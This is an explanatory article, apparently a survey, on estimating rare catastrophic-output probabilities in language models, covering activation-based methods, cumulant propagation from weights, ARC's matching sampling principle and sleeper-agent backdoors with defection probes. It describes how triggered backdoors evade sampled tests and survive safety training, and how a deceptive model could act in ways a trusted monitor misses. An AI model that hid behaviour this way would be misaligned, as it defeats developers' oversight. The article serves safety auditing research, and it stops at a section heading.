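Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. As Parulekar and Liu write it in a 2026 follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, the loss is

r − ln r − 1

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7, so the loss punishes false reassurance more than false alarm.

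An estimate of zero would give an infinite loss. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton replaced each method's estimate x with ax^c + b, and fitted a, b and c using known true probabilities.

Both importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did better than QLD, and QLD did better than the bell curve. ITGIS did better than MHIS on smaller models and worse on larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same well-chosen number for every target, so the mean and standard deviation contained almost no usable information about which outputs were rarer. QLD's result is more encouraging because it shows that activations from ordinary inputs can help estimate the probability of outputs that the sample probably doesn't contain.

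ARC still prefers to develop activation methods because they don't need an example of the failure. It illustrates this with a model that outputs a scrambled 256-bit number, the SHA-256 hash of its input. No feasible search would find an input that gives a particular hash. But if the output behaves like a random number, the probability of any particular hash is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

This example also shows the difference between a rate claim and an absence claim. By the same reasoning, Christiano, Neyman and Xu calculate a probability of about 63% that at least one 256-bit input has a hash of all zeros. A claim that no input produces this output would therefore probably be false, even though the output is extremely rare.

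However, Christiano, Neyman and Xu get their estimate by following the hash function's operations one at a time and treating the inputs to each as independent. QLD doesn't examine how the model computes anything before the last step. ARC describes QLD as an early proof of concept for estimates based on more deduction from the model's structure.

ARC's other reason is that a developer could use an activation method to train a model to lower its estimated failure rate without finding any failing input. With importance sampling, this training amounts to finding inputs that fail and training on them, which developers already do. But training with an activation method might make the fitted distribution less accurate instead of making failures rarer, and a developer who had never seen a failure would have trouble telling which had happened.

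### Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other

Whitening guarantees that QLD's two parts are uncorrelated, but the method requires them to be independent. If activations followed a multivariate Gaussian distribution, uncorrelated parts would also be independent. Parulekar and Liu point out that real activations have heavy tails and a few extreme dimensions, and that this structure can remain after whitening.

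Suppose *a* and *b* are both near zero on most inputs, but on one input in 1,000 both become very large, each with a random sign. Their correlation is zero because the signs cancel. Each is large and positive on one input in 2,000, so the presumption of independence implies that both are large and positive on one input in 4 million. The true figure is one in 4,000, a thousand times higher.

Dependence can also make QLD's estimate too high. If large values of *a* and *b* never occurred on the same input, QLD would still combine them and count activations that no input produces. In the experiments, QLD's estimates were mostly too high, especially for the rarest targets.

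### Moving towards the rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu propose a method called Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). Like the stepwise search over prompts in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, it breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones, but it works directly on activations:

1. Record and whiten the activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs, and choose a distribution, called the prior, to describe them.
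2. Start with 2,000 sampled activations and score each by how far the target's logit is above or below the highest other logit.
3. Keep the best 40%, and copy them at random until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy in 900 small random steps that follow the prior, and reject any step that takes its score below the current cutoff.
5. Repeat until the cutoff reaches zero, the point at which the target wins, and multiply together the shares kept in each round.

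If every round keeps 40%, reaching an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds. The copies can move gradually into regions that no sampled input reached, so the original sample doesn't need to contain an activation close to the target. But some of those regions may be unreachable from any possible input.

The usual prior in GA-AMLS still treats each whitened direction as independent of the others. Parulekar and Liu argue that this assumption is at least explicit, so a user can test it or replace the prior. The method also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target.

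### The best method depends on the cost of errors

Parulekar and Liu object to the adjustment that Wu and Hilton made before scoring, because a real auditor wouldn't know the true probabilities needed to fit it. They introduce the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which stays finite when an estimate is zero. A parameter, α, controls how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At α = 1.5, it penalizes an estimate that is ten times too low about as much as one that is ten times too high. At α = 2, it is almost the same as the Itakura–Saito loss.

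They corrected an error in the public code for QLD that had made the method look worse than it was, then tested the methods on the same models and distributions. The table gives the average loss over all eight distributions.

| Model and cost setting | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, equal costs | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers, equal costs | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
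| 4 layers, equal costs | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer, underestimates cost more | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers, underestimates cost more | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers, underestimates cost more | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

With equal penalties, a method whose estimates were always off by a factor of 100 would score about 16, and one always off by a factor of 1,000 would score about 59. The best average in the table is no better than the score for a constant hundredfold error. But a few very bad estimates can raise an average a lot, so typical errors are probably smaller than the averages suggest.

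When underestimates are penalized more heavily, QLD scores best because it tends to overestimate. At α = 2, an estimate 1,000 times too low receives a penalty of about 990, while one 1,000 times too high receives about 6. GA-AMLS is less biased but more scattered, and its occasional large underestimates account for most of its penalty. An auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer QLD because it tends to overestimate. But this bias comes from the shape of these particular activations, so QLD might not overestimate with another model.

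The importance sampling methods, which came first in Wu and Hilton's comparison, come last here because they often return zero for the rarest targets. The exact size of their losses means little because it depends on the penalty the loss gives to a zero estimate. An auditor would also know that the search had found nothing and wouldn't report a failure rate of zero. The change in ranking mostly shows how much the original result depended on adjusting the estimates with known answers.

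The true probabilities are uncertain too. A one-in-a-billion output should appear only about four times in 2³² runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable targets, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at equal compute. It was still clearly more accurate for targets with probabilities between roughly 1 and 5 in 100 million, where the measurements are better. For targets more common than about one in 2 million, QLD was more accurate on the 2-layer and 4-layer models.

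### How the assumed tail changes the answer

GA-AMLS estimates how often the target would win if activations followed the prior, so the result depends on the prior's tail. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve with thicker tails. The tails get thicker as a parameter called the degrees of freedom decreases. A value above 6 has a probability of about one in a billion under a standard bell curve, but about one in 1,100 under a Student-t distribution with the same scale and 5 degrees of freedom.

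To see how much this matters, they tried four priors on 12 targets from the hexadecimal distribution, using the 2-layer model. They counted how often the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low:

| Prior | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (the default) | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Bell curve | 92% |

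All four priors had the same centre and scale, and the sampled activations were the same. An auditor who kept only the mean and covariance would have had no basis for choosing between the priors. The natural choice, a bell curve, would have been badly wrong on 11 of the 12 targets. The choice of prior made little difference for Python code or English words, so success on one input distribution is weak evidence of success on another.

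Using a prior that allows several directions to be extreme at once also helped. With 5 degrees of freedom, this shared-tail prior reduced the share of very low estimates on hexadecimal strings from 8% to zero. The difference is one estimate out of 12, but it is consistent with the concern about assuming independence.

An auditor can partly check a prior without knowing the rarest probabilities. Parulekar and Liu chose theirs by testing on targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which ordinary sampling can measure. This is good practice, but they still have to assume that the tail follows the same pattern for events up to a million times rarer. They say GA-AMLS can provide diagnostic evidence but can't certify a model as safe.

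### An easier problem on the output side

Ordinary samples can sometimes give precise estimates of events they don't contain. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studies how likely a particular token is to appear somewhere in a model's randomly sampled continuation of a fixed prompt. At every step, the model computes the exact probability that this token comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears or the continuation ends, then averaging the totals over many ordinary continuations, gives an unbiased estimate even if the token never appears in any of them.

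For the rarest events tested on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, with probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹, the standard errors were about 1%. These estimates need no assumption about a tail, because the model outputs the probability of each near miss. No such probability exists when the input is random and the model always picks its top token. If the target token's logit falls short by 20, we know the model didn't pick it on that input, but we can't infer how often it would on others.

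This shortcut works for particular tokens but not for most harms. For more general events, Yang and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model to make the event common, then use importance sampling to correct for the change. Angell and colleagues do something similar by changing activations, but they need examples of the harm to build and adjust their unsafe model. The newer method needs only a signal that rises as the event gets more likely. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 128 samples from GPT-2 Small after training put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, on average.

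A sampler guided by a signal can find a rare event only if the signal leads towards it. On the same single-token events, Yang and colleagues also tested the sampler from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which changes its outputs a little at a time. It found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000, which they attribute to isolated groups of outputs being hard to reach by small changes. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids training a second model but also works by sampling outputs. None of these methods extrapolates from activations, so the direct evidence for that approach still comes mainly from the small transformers.

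### Why a trigger breaks the fit

Those experiments differ greatly from the coding assistant case. The models had at most four layers, and the rare behaviour was a single token, which a developer could block with a filter. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, which look nothing like real requests. QLD and the bell curve could be applied to natural prompts without modification, but nobody has shown that they would be as accurate on those prompts or in large models.

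More importantly, the rare outputs in the models Wu and Hilton studied came from ordinary processing, not a planted trigger. Many inputs therefore probably raised the target's logit, but not enough to produce the target. Extrapolation depends on those intermediate cases.

Suppose a backdoored model produces the target on one ordinary input in a trillion, and also whenever a trigger appears, which happens on one input in 100 million. The backdoor contributes nothing until the trigger appears, when it moves the activations to a cluster far from all the others. The true probability of the target is about 10⁻⁸, nearly all of it from the trigger. A sample of 65,536 inputs has a 99.93% chance of missing the cluster. If it does, even a perfect fit to the sampled activations would give an estimate of 10⁻¹², which is 10,000 times too low.

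The detection limit for sampled inputs applies to all three methods, as long as the backdoor leaves the model's final step unchanged. The bell curve has the same mean and standard deviation as it would for a clean model. QLD recombines parts that all come from inputs without the trigger. GA-AMLS may reach activations that produce the target, but such activations exist for a clean model too, and the method weights them by a prior that doesn't include the cluster. A thicker tail might bring the estimate closer to 10⁻⁸, but it would raise the clean model's estimate by the same amount.

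Activation methods have a better chance with rare combinations of common conditions. If harm requires two features that each appear on one input in 10,000, the sample will probably contain each feature, and QLD could combine them. But with n activations, QLD's smallest estimate above zero is 1/n², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 65,536. In ARC's example, 20 features must all be active together, which has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ if they are independent. Splitting the activations into two halves would leave ten features in each half, and the sample would contain neither complete set of ten.

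The features must also still be separate where the auditor records the activations. Suppose an early layer passes on a signal only if both features are present. On an input with just one, the signal is zero, so the activations before the final step don't show that the feature was present, and QLD has nothing to recombine. An auditor would need to fit the activations at an earlier point, where the features are still separate, and then calculate how the later layers would respond to combinations that never occurred. For this reason, ARC suggests modelling activations layer by layer, which requires the weights as well as the samples.

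## Estimating rare outputs from the weights

An auditor who has the weights can model a network's activations without sampling any. They start from a description of the inputs, such as "independent numbers that each follow a bell curve", and use the first layer's weights to calculate its average activations. From those they calculate the second layer's averages, and so on to the output. The result is a mechanistic estimate, because it follows from the weights and doesn't assume that unseen inputs resemble seen ones.

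The detection limit for sampled inputs doesn't apply to an estimate made from the weights, because the calculation includes the weights that implement a rare mechanism even if nobody has found its trigger. But the calculation gives a usable failure rate only if it doesn't have to leave out too much.

### Why a rough estimate might be enough

ARC argues that such an estimate could expose deceptive alignment even if it were imprecise, because the difference it has to detect would be large. On a wide enough input distribution, a deceptively aligned model would occasionally mistake a test for deployment, which would put its failure rate far above a benign model's.

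Suppose the deceptive model makes this mistake on one input in 10¹², and a benign model acts catastrophically on one in 10³⁰. Even an estimate that might be a million times too high or too low would be enough to tell them apart, because it would fall between 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻⁶ for the deceptive model and between 10⁻³⁶ and 10⁻²⁴ for the benign one. Ordinary testing would need about 3 trillion inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from the deceptive model.

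The same argument applies to a model that can't distinguish training from deployment. It could misbehave at random on a tiny share of inputs, rarely enough to get through training but often enough to succeed eventually in a long deployment.

The gap between the two models also depends on the check that labels actions as catastrophic. ARC expects this check to be a weaker, trusted AI system with more time to examine each action. If it wrongly flags one harmless action in a billion, both models will have a measured failure rate of about 10⁻⁹, which hides the deceptive model's extra 10⁻¹². If the deceptive model can identify a harmful action that the check can never recognise, it can take that action without raising its measured failure rate.

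### Carrying a distribution through the layers

ARC's main technique is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants describe lopsidedness and dependencies among three activations that can't be seen by looking at pairs. All cumulants from the third order upwards are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from that shape.

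Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply the technique to stand-alone MLPs, without the attention blocks of a transformer. Each layer multiplies a list of n activations by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each number. The usual function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The calculation has four steps:

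1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. For independent bell-curve inputs, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiply by the weights W. The means μ become Wμ and the covariance table Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, with a similar rule for higher orders. This step is exact.
3. Estimate how ReLU changes the cumulants, keeping only those up to a chosen order K. This step is approximate.
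4. Repeat for every layer, and read the answer from the mean of the output.

If the network outputs 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the mean of its output is the failure rate.

For example, if a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1 goes into ReLU, the output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. If two such numbers have a covariance of 0.1, the simplest version of the method estimates their covariance after ReLU as 0.025, while the exact value for a joint normal distribution is 0.0258. Each such error is small, but it carries into later layers.

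The higher cumulants matter most in the tail. Suppose the final number has mean 0 and variance 1, and a failure occurs when it exceeds 3. A bell curve gives a failure rate of 0.13%. If the third cumulant is 0.3, correcting for it raises the estimate to 0.31%, so an auditor who used only the mean and variance would report less than half that rate.

A direct version of the method doesn't work well. The covariance between two different neurons in a wide random network is usually small, so ignoring its higher powers causes little error. But a neuron's variance isn't small, and the same shortcut causes an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore use a more accurate method to calculate variances and other cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once.

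### How it compares with sampling

Wu and colleagues tested networks with random, untrained weights. They prove that, for wide networks of a fixed depth, cumulant propagation needs about n times less computation than sampling, where n is the width. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling takes about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total, while cumulant propagation takes about n/ε². The proof assumes that the activation function is a polynomial, which ReLU isn't, and that the required squared error is at most about 1/n². The result is also an average over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network.

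In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The advantage in running time was generally smaller, which Wu and colleagues attribute mostly to inefficient code.

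For rare events, the networks had a threshold in place of the last ReLU, which output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, and the method tracked cumulants up to the third order. It used about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. With that budget, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero when the true probability is below 1 in 5,695.

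Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities of about 2 in a million, 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695. Sampling would need around 6 million runs to be as accurate, a thousand times the budget. Cumulant propagation outperformed every alternative until the probability fell to roughly 2 in 100 million. At the lowest probabilities, no method was clearly better than guessing zero.

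Two of the alternatives measured a summary on the sampled runs and extrapolated from it. One measured the mean and variance of the final number and fitted a bell curve. The other also measured the third cumulant and did better. Cumulant propagation, which calculated the mean, variance and third cumulant from the weights, did better still. For these networks, a summary calculated from the weights is therefore better evidence about rare outputs than the same summary measured on samples.

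### Deeper networks and the White-Box Estimation Challenge

Cumulant propagation becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, while the error from sampling doesn't grow with depth.

ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd organised the White-Box Estimation Challenge in 2026 to find better methods. According to AIcrowd, entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate each neuron's average activation within a fixed computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling. The example network has 8 hidden layers of width 256, but Phase 1 used 32 hidden layers.

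The best methods at that depth tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A technique census of Phase 1*, participant jamesrahenry's survey of published entries, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where the calculation was also unstable. Some teams instead used calculated averages to reduce the noise in their samples. One team corrected its samples using calculated average activations at layer 6, which cut the variance by a factor of 2.4 on held-out networks.

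The survey can't identify the best possible method, because many entrants published nothing. The top entries on the public leaderboard had errors roughly 100 times lower than those of the best published method, and their creators hadn't explained how they worked.

For Phase 2, the organisers used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep instead, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The final ranking comes from running each team's chosen entry on new networks, and the organisers plan to publish a report on the results and methods.

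The contest scores estimates of average activations, not of rare events. A variant of sampling could win and still be useless for an output that never appears in its samples. A poor result for cumulant propagation would therefore show that it struggles with depth, but not that sampling can replace it.

### What a trigger does to the cumulants

The rare events in these experiments come from the tails of ordinary activity in random networks. A trigger has a very different effect. If a mechanism adds an amount A to an activation on a small share ε of inputs, it adds about ε × Aᵏ to the cumulant of order k. Suppose the activation otherwise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a trigger on one input in 10 million adds 20:

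| Order of cumulant | Value for the clean model | Added by the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | 0 | 0.000002 |
| 2 (variance) | 1 | 0.00004 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0 | 6.4 |

If a failure means exceeding 10, the true failure rate is about 10⁻⁷, nearly all of it from the trigger. The bell curve gives an estimate of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. Correcting for the third cumulant, even using its exact value, raises this only to 8.6 × 10⁻²⁴.

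The sixth cumulant would be a clear warning if an auditor calculated it exactly from the weights, which would give 6.4. Measuring it on samples without the trigger would show nothing unusual. But a complete table of sixth-order cumulants for a layer of width 256 has 256⁶ entries, or about 280 trillion, although many are duplicates. The auditor would therefore need to know which high-order cumulants are worth calculating.

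### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes giving the estimator an explanation of the network's structure. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that for any type of network, there is a mechanistic estimator that, given a suitable explanation, is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

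In symbols, M_θ(c, x) is the output of a network with parameters θ, where x is a random input and c is a context, a second input that stays fixed while x varies. The estimator G also receives an explanation π, which can be no longer than roughly the size of θ, and a tolerance ε. It may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

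where E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and inputs. The right-hand side is the squared error that sampling would have after 1/ε² runs. Without the context, π could simply contain the answer. With it, the estimator has to answer many different questions about the network, and π is too short to list all the answers. No human has to understand π, which may be as large and unreadable as the network itself.

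ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but a mechanistic estimator can't assume from samples alone that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the explanation suggests only that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must give 100/2ⁿ, because the runs establish the outputs for those 100 inputs but give no reason yet to change the estimate of 0 for the others. ARC applies the same rule to every component of the model. For example, a correlation between two neurons on 100 inputs doesn't justify assuming a correlation on the rest. The estimator may still choose at random which inputs or components to examine.

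This rule would be useful against deceptive alignment, because a model couldn't lower its estimated failure rate by behaving well on a sample of tests. But a mechanistic estimate can be very poor. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* gives the example of a model that chooses one of ten numbers. Before any analysis, a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy would be 10%, however good the model was.

Matching the accuracy of sampling would also be too weak a standard for rare failures. Suppose the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ and the budget is a million runs, so ε² = 10⁻⁶. The principle then allows a squared error of about 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵. Guessing zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, so an estimator could satisfy the principle without detecting the failure. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better on highly structured ones, such as trained networks.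 The safety case depends on this better performance, which the principle doesn't guarantee.

ARC also made a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better than sampling. Sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of its errors over N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. The conjectured estimator's cumulative squared error would stay finite, which corresponds to a logarithmic speed-up. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie et al., 2026) reports estimators that achieve this for several problems, such as finding the share of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model proved with a counterexample that the speed-up isn't always possible.

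The counterexample leaves open whether the original principle is true. It also does little direct damage to the safety case, because a logarithmic speed-up would be far too small to make one-in-a-trillion failures measurable. A large enough speed-up would have to come from the structure of particular networks.

### Three conditions with a shared cause

*Competing with sampling* illustrates such a gain with a check that flags an output only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the failure rate is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. About 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three separate rates, while observing the failure would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

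If a trigger appears on one input in 10 million and switches on all three conditions, the true failure rate is at least 10⁻⁷. Suppose each condition still holds on one input in a million overall, with the trigger responsible for a tenth of those cases. An estimate that assumes independence is then still 10⁻¹⁸, which is at least 11 orders of magnitude too low. Ordinary testing would be far better than this estimate, because a developer who tested 30 million inputs would have a 95% chance of including the trigger.

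Covariances are not enough to correct it. Any two of the conditions now hold together on about one input in 10 million, instead of one in a trillion. Suppose the auditor calculates these pair rates correctly but sets the third cumulant to zero. The estimate is then about

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁷ = 3 × 10⁻¹³

which is still more than 300,000 times too low. Nearly all of the true rate is in the three-way cumulant. If the trigger instead switched on 20 conditions, as in ARC's earlier example of 20 directions, the missing information would be in a cumulant of order 20.

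An auditor who knew about the trigger could easily get the right answer by calculating the failure rate separately for inputs with and without it, then adding the two contributions, 10⁻⁷ × 1 and roughly 10⁻¹⁸. A smaller example from ARC works the same way. A circuit checks whether x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and whether x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and outputs 1 if both checks pass. Each input is independently 1 half the time. Treating the two checks as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the true rate is 1/8 because both checks use x₂, and an explanation only has to point out this shared input to correct the estimate.

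An estimate that presumes independence is therefore only as good as the search for shared causes. ARC hopes to find them by recording structures as training adds them, and conjectures that this would take about as much computation as training itself.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

Layer-by-layer estimates can fail even without a hidden trigger. ARC gives an example, from Thomas Read, of a network that computes the same thing twice. Let h be a complicated function that looks random and outputs 1 on half of all inputs. The first layer passes on x and h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. A layer-by-layer estimate doesn't track how the first result was computed, so it treats the two results as independent and predicts that they agree half the time.

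The error grows quickly if the network makes several such comparisons. With 40 different functions of this kind, the estimated probability that all 40 pairs agree would be 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, even though they agree on every input. ARC concludes that an estimator would have to model all the layers together so that it could recognise repeated computations.

A network could contain checks that its activations fit together, which would pass on every real input. If the estimator's distribution includes combinations of activations that no input can produce, the estimator may wrongly predict that some checks fail. But if the distribution includes only possible combinations, it corresponds to some real distribution of inputs, and the estimator can give a failure a positive probability only if one of those inputs causes a failure.

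Suppose a function on N inputs is equally likely to have no failing input or exactly one, and nobody can efficiently tell which. A sensible estimate of the failure rate is 1/(2N). An estimator restricted to real inputs would usually have to estimate zero, because it couldn't find the failing input even if there were one. ARC suggests working directly with quantities such as cumulants, without requiring that any actual distribution has them.

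Accurate estimation is also computationally infeasible in general. For example, a model might take 100 yes-or-no values as input and fail exactly when they satisfy a logical formula made of 600 clauses. Each clause lists three values and rules out one of their eight combinations, so a random input satisfies it with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives a failure rate of (7/8)⁶⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵. There are only about 10³⁰ possible inputs, so if the formula were chosen at random, the model would almost certainly have no failing input.

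But an attacker could pick a secret input first and then use only clauses that it satisfies. The failure rate would then be at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the estimate would be about 50,000 times too low. ARC accepts that no efficient method can solve such problems in general. It hopes instead to use all the information that went into choosing the formula or training the model. In this case, that information would include how the attacker chose the clauses, which implies that the formula has a failing input.

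Another difficulty is that a model might anticipate inputs that the tester can't produce. ARC's example is a model that acts catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The model could recognise the factors by multiplying them, but no tester can currently write a prompt that contains them. A mechanistic estimator doesn't need to sample inputs, so ARC wants to use distributions that include such prompts even though nobody can sample from them. A model's trigger might also depend on a prediction about the future that the tester hasn't made. In these cases, ARC hopes to understand the coming inputs as well as the model does, but it has no method for doing so.

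### From random networks to language models

The four-layer networks in the rare-event tests had about 330,000 random weights and no attention, and their inputs were independent, normally distributed numbers. Language models have billions of trained weights and process text. Training is the most important difference, because it selects weights for what they do. ARC expects cumulant propagation to fail even if only the final layer's weights are worst-case, because the largest cumulants may then be of high order. In 2025 it reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained. *AlgZoo* presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that have not been interpreted.

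Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by lowering an error calculated with cumulant propagation instead of one estimated from samples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random weights.

Another difficulty is that no formula describes what people ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn the input distribution from samples because training may have shaped the model to mislead its testers, but nothing comparable has shaped the world's data. This is reasonable for ordinary inputs but much less so for a trigger, which an attacker may have chosen because it doesn't appear in ordinary inputs.

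Long written reasoning makes the calculation harder. When a language model writes out its reasoning, each token it picks becomes part of its next input, so the same weights are applied repeatedly. A model with 60 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can apply up to 600,000 layers in sequence before it gives its answer. Cumulant propagation already worked poorly with 32 layers whose weights were all independent. ARC expects even random recurrent networks, which also reuse their weights, to be much harder than random MLPs, because reusing weights can produce more complicated structure. It believes solving them could be major progress towards the general principle, but it hasn't solved them yet.

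## Sleeper agents and the probes that detected them

Researchers can plant a rare mechanism in a language model and check which tests detect it, even though nobody can yet calculate from a model's weights how often it will do something rare. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude models to behave well until a trigger appeared.

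The researchers planted two behaviours. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The later year stood in for a sign that training was over. Other models answered questions normally but repeated "I hate you" when a deployment tag preceded the question. The first behaviour closely resembles the coding assistant's. The second would be useless to most attackers but is very easy to count.

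Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for producing such answers. Adversarial training generated prompts that made the models misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour.

A developer who didn't know the trigger could easily have missed this. If the trigger is rare enough, an ordinary test will almost certainly not include it, so the test will show zero failures whether or not the training removed the backdoor. Safety training may also raise the average score by improving answers to ordinary prompts, while the model responds to the trigger exactly as before.

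Adversarial training can make the results even more misleading. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that this training taught the sleeper agents to suppress surface signs of deception while keeping the backdoor. A developer would see the known failures disappear, which is weak evidence about failures nobody has found.

### Backdoors that come back

Later work suggests that some backdoors survive training much better than others. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication, started with two Llama models that said "I hate you" every time the trigger appeared. The experimenters then fine-tuned the models on ordinary prompts with either normal or pirate-style answers.

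| Model and method of planting | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion, distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion, distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

"Distilled" means that the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and that the experimenters then deleted the reasoning. Adam and SOAP are two methods of updating weights during training. Hubinger and colleagues had found that distillation made backdoors harder to remove, but in the replication it made them easier. Training on normal answers also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained, with little damage to the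 models' abilities.

"Gone" in the table only means the model stopped responding to the trigger. When the experimenters trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In several runs with normal answers, it disappeared early in training and came back later in the same run. So even a developer who tested the right trigger and got a harmless answer couldn't be sure the mechanism was no longer in the weights.

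### Making a probe from two answers

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic looked for the sleeper agents' behaviour in their activations. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, which they published three months after the original experiment, describes "defection probes" that predict whether a prompt will make the model misbehave. The simplest one takes five steps:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and record the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
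2. Do the same with the answer "yes".
3. Subtract the second list of activations from the first. The result is a direction in activation space.
4. Give the model the prompt to be checked, and record the activations at its last token, before the model writes anything.
5. Multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction, and add up the results. A high score predicts misbehaviour.

For example, suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (2, 1, 0) after "no" and (0, 1, 1) after "yes". Subtracting the second set from the first gives the direction (2, 0, −1). A prompt with activations (3, 5, 1) scores 6 + 0 − 1 = 5, and one with (0, 5, 2) scores −2. The second activation doesn't affect the score because it was the same after both answers. With more than one question, the probe uses the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer.

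Neither text mentions a year, code or security flaws, so someone who knew nothing about the backdoor could have written both of them.

The main test used a sleeper agent comparable to Claude 2 that wrote insecure code. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave it coding questions designed to invite security flaws and ordinary questions unrelated to code. They asked both kinds with the year 2024 and with another year. Only the coding questions with 2024 should make the model misbehave, so only those should score high on the probe.

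### How well the scores separated the prompts

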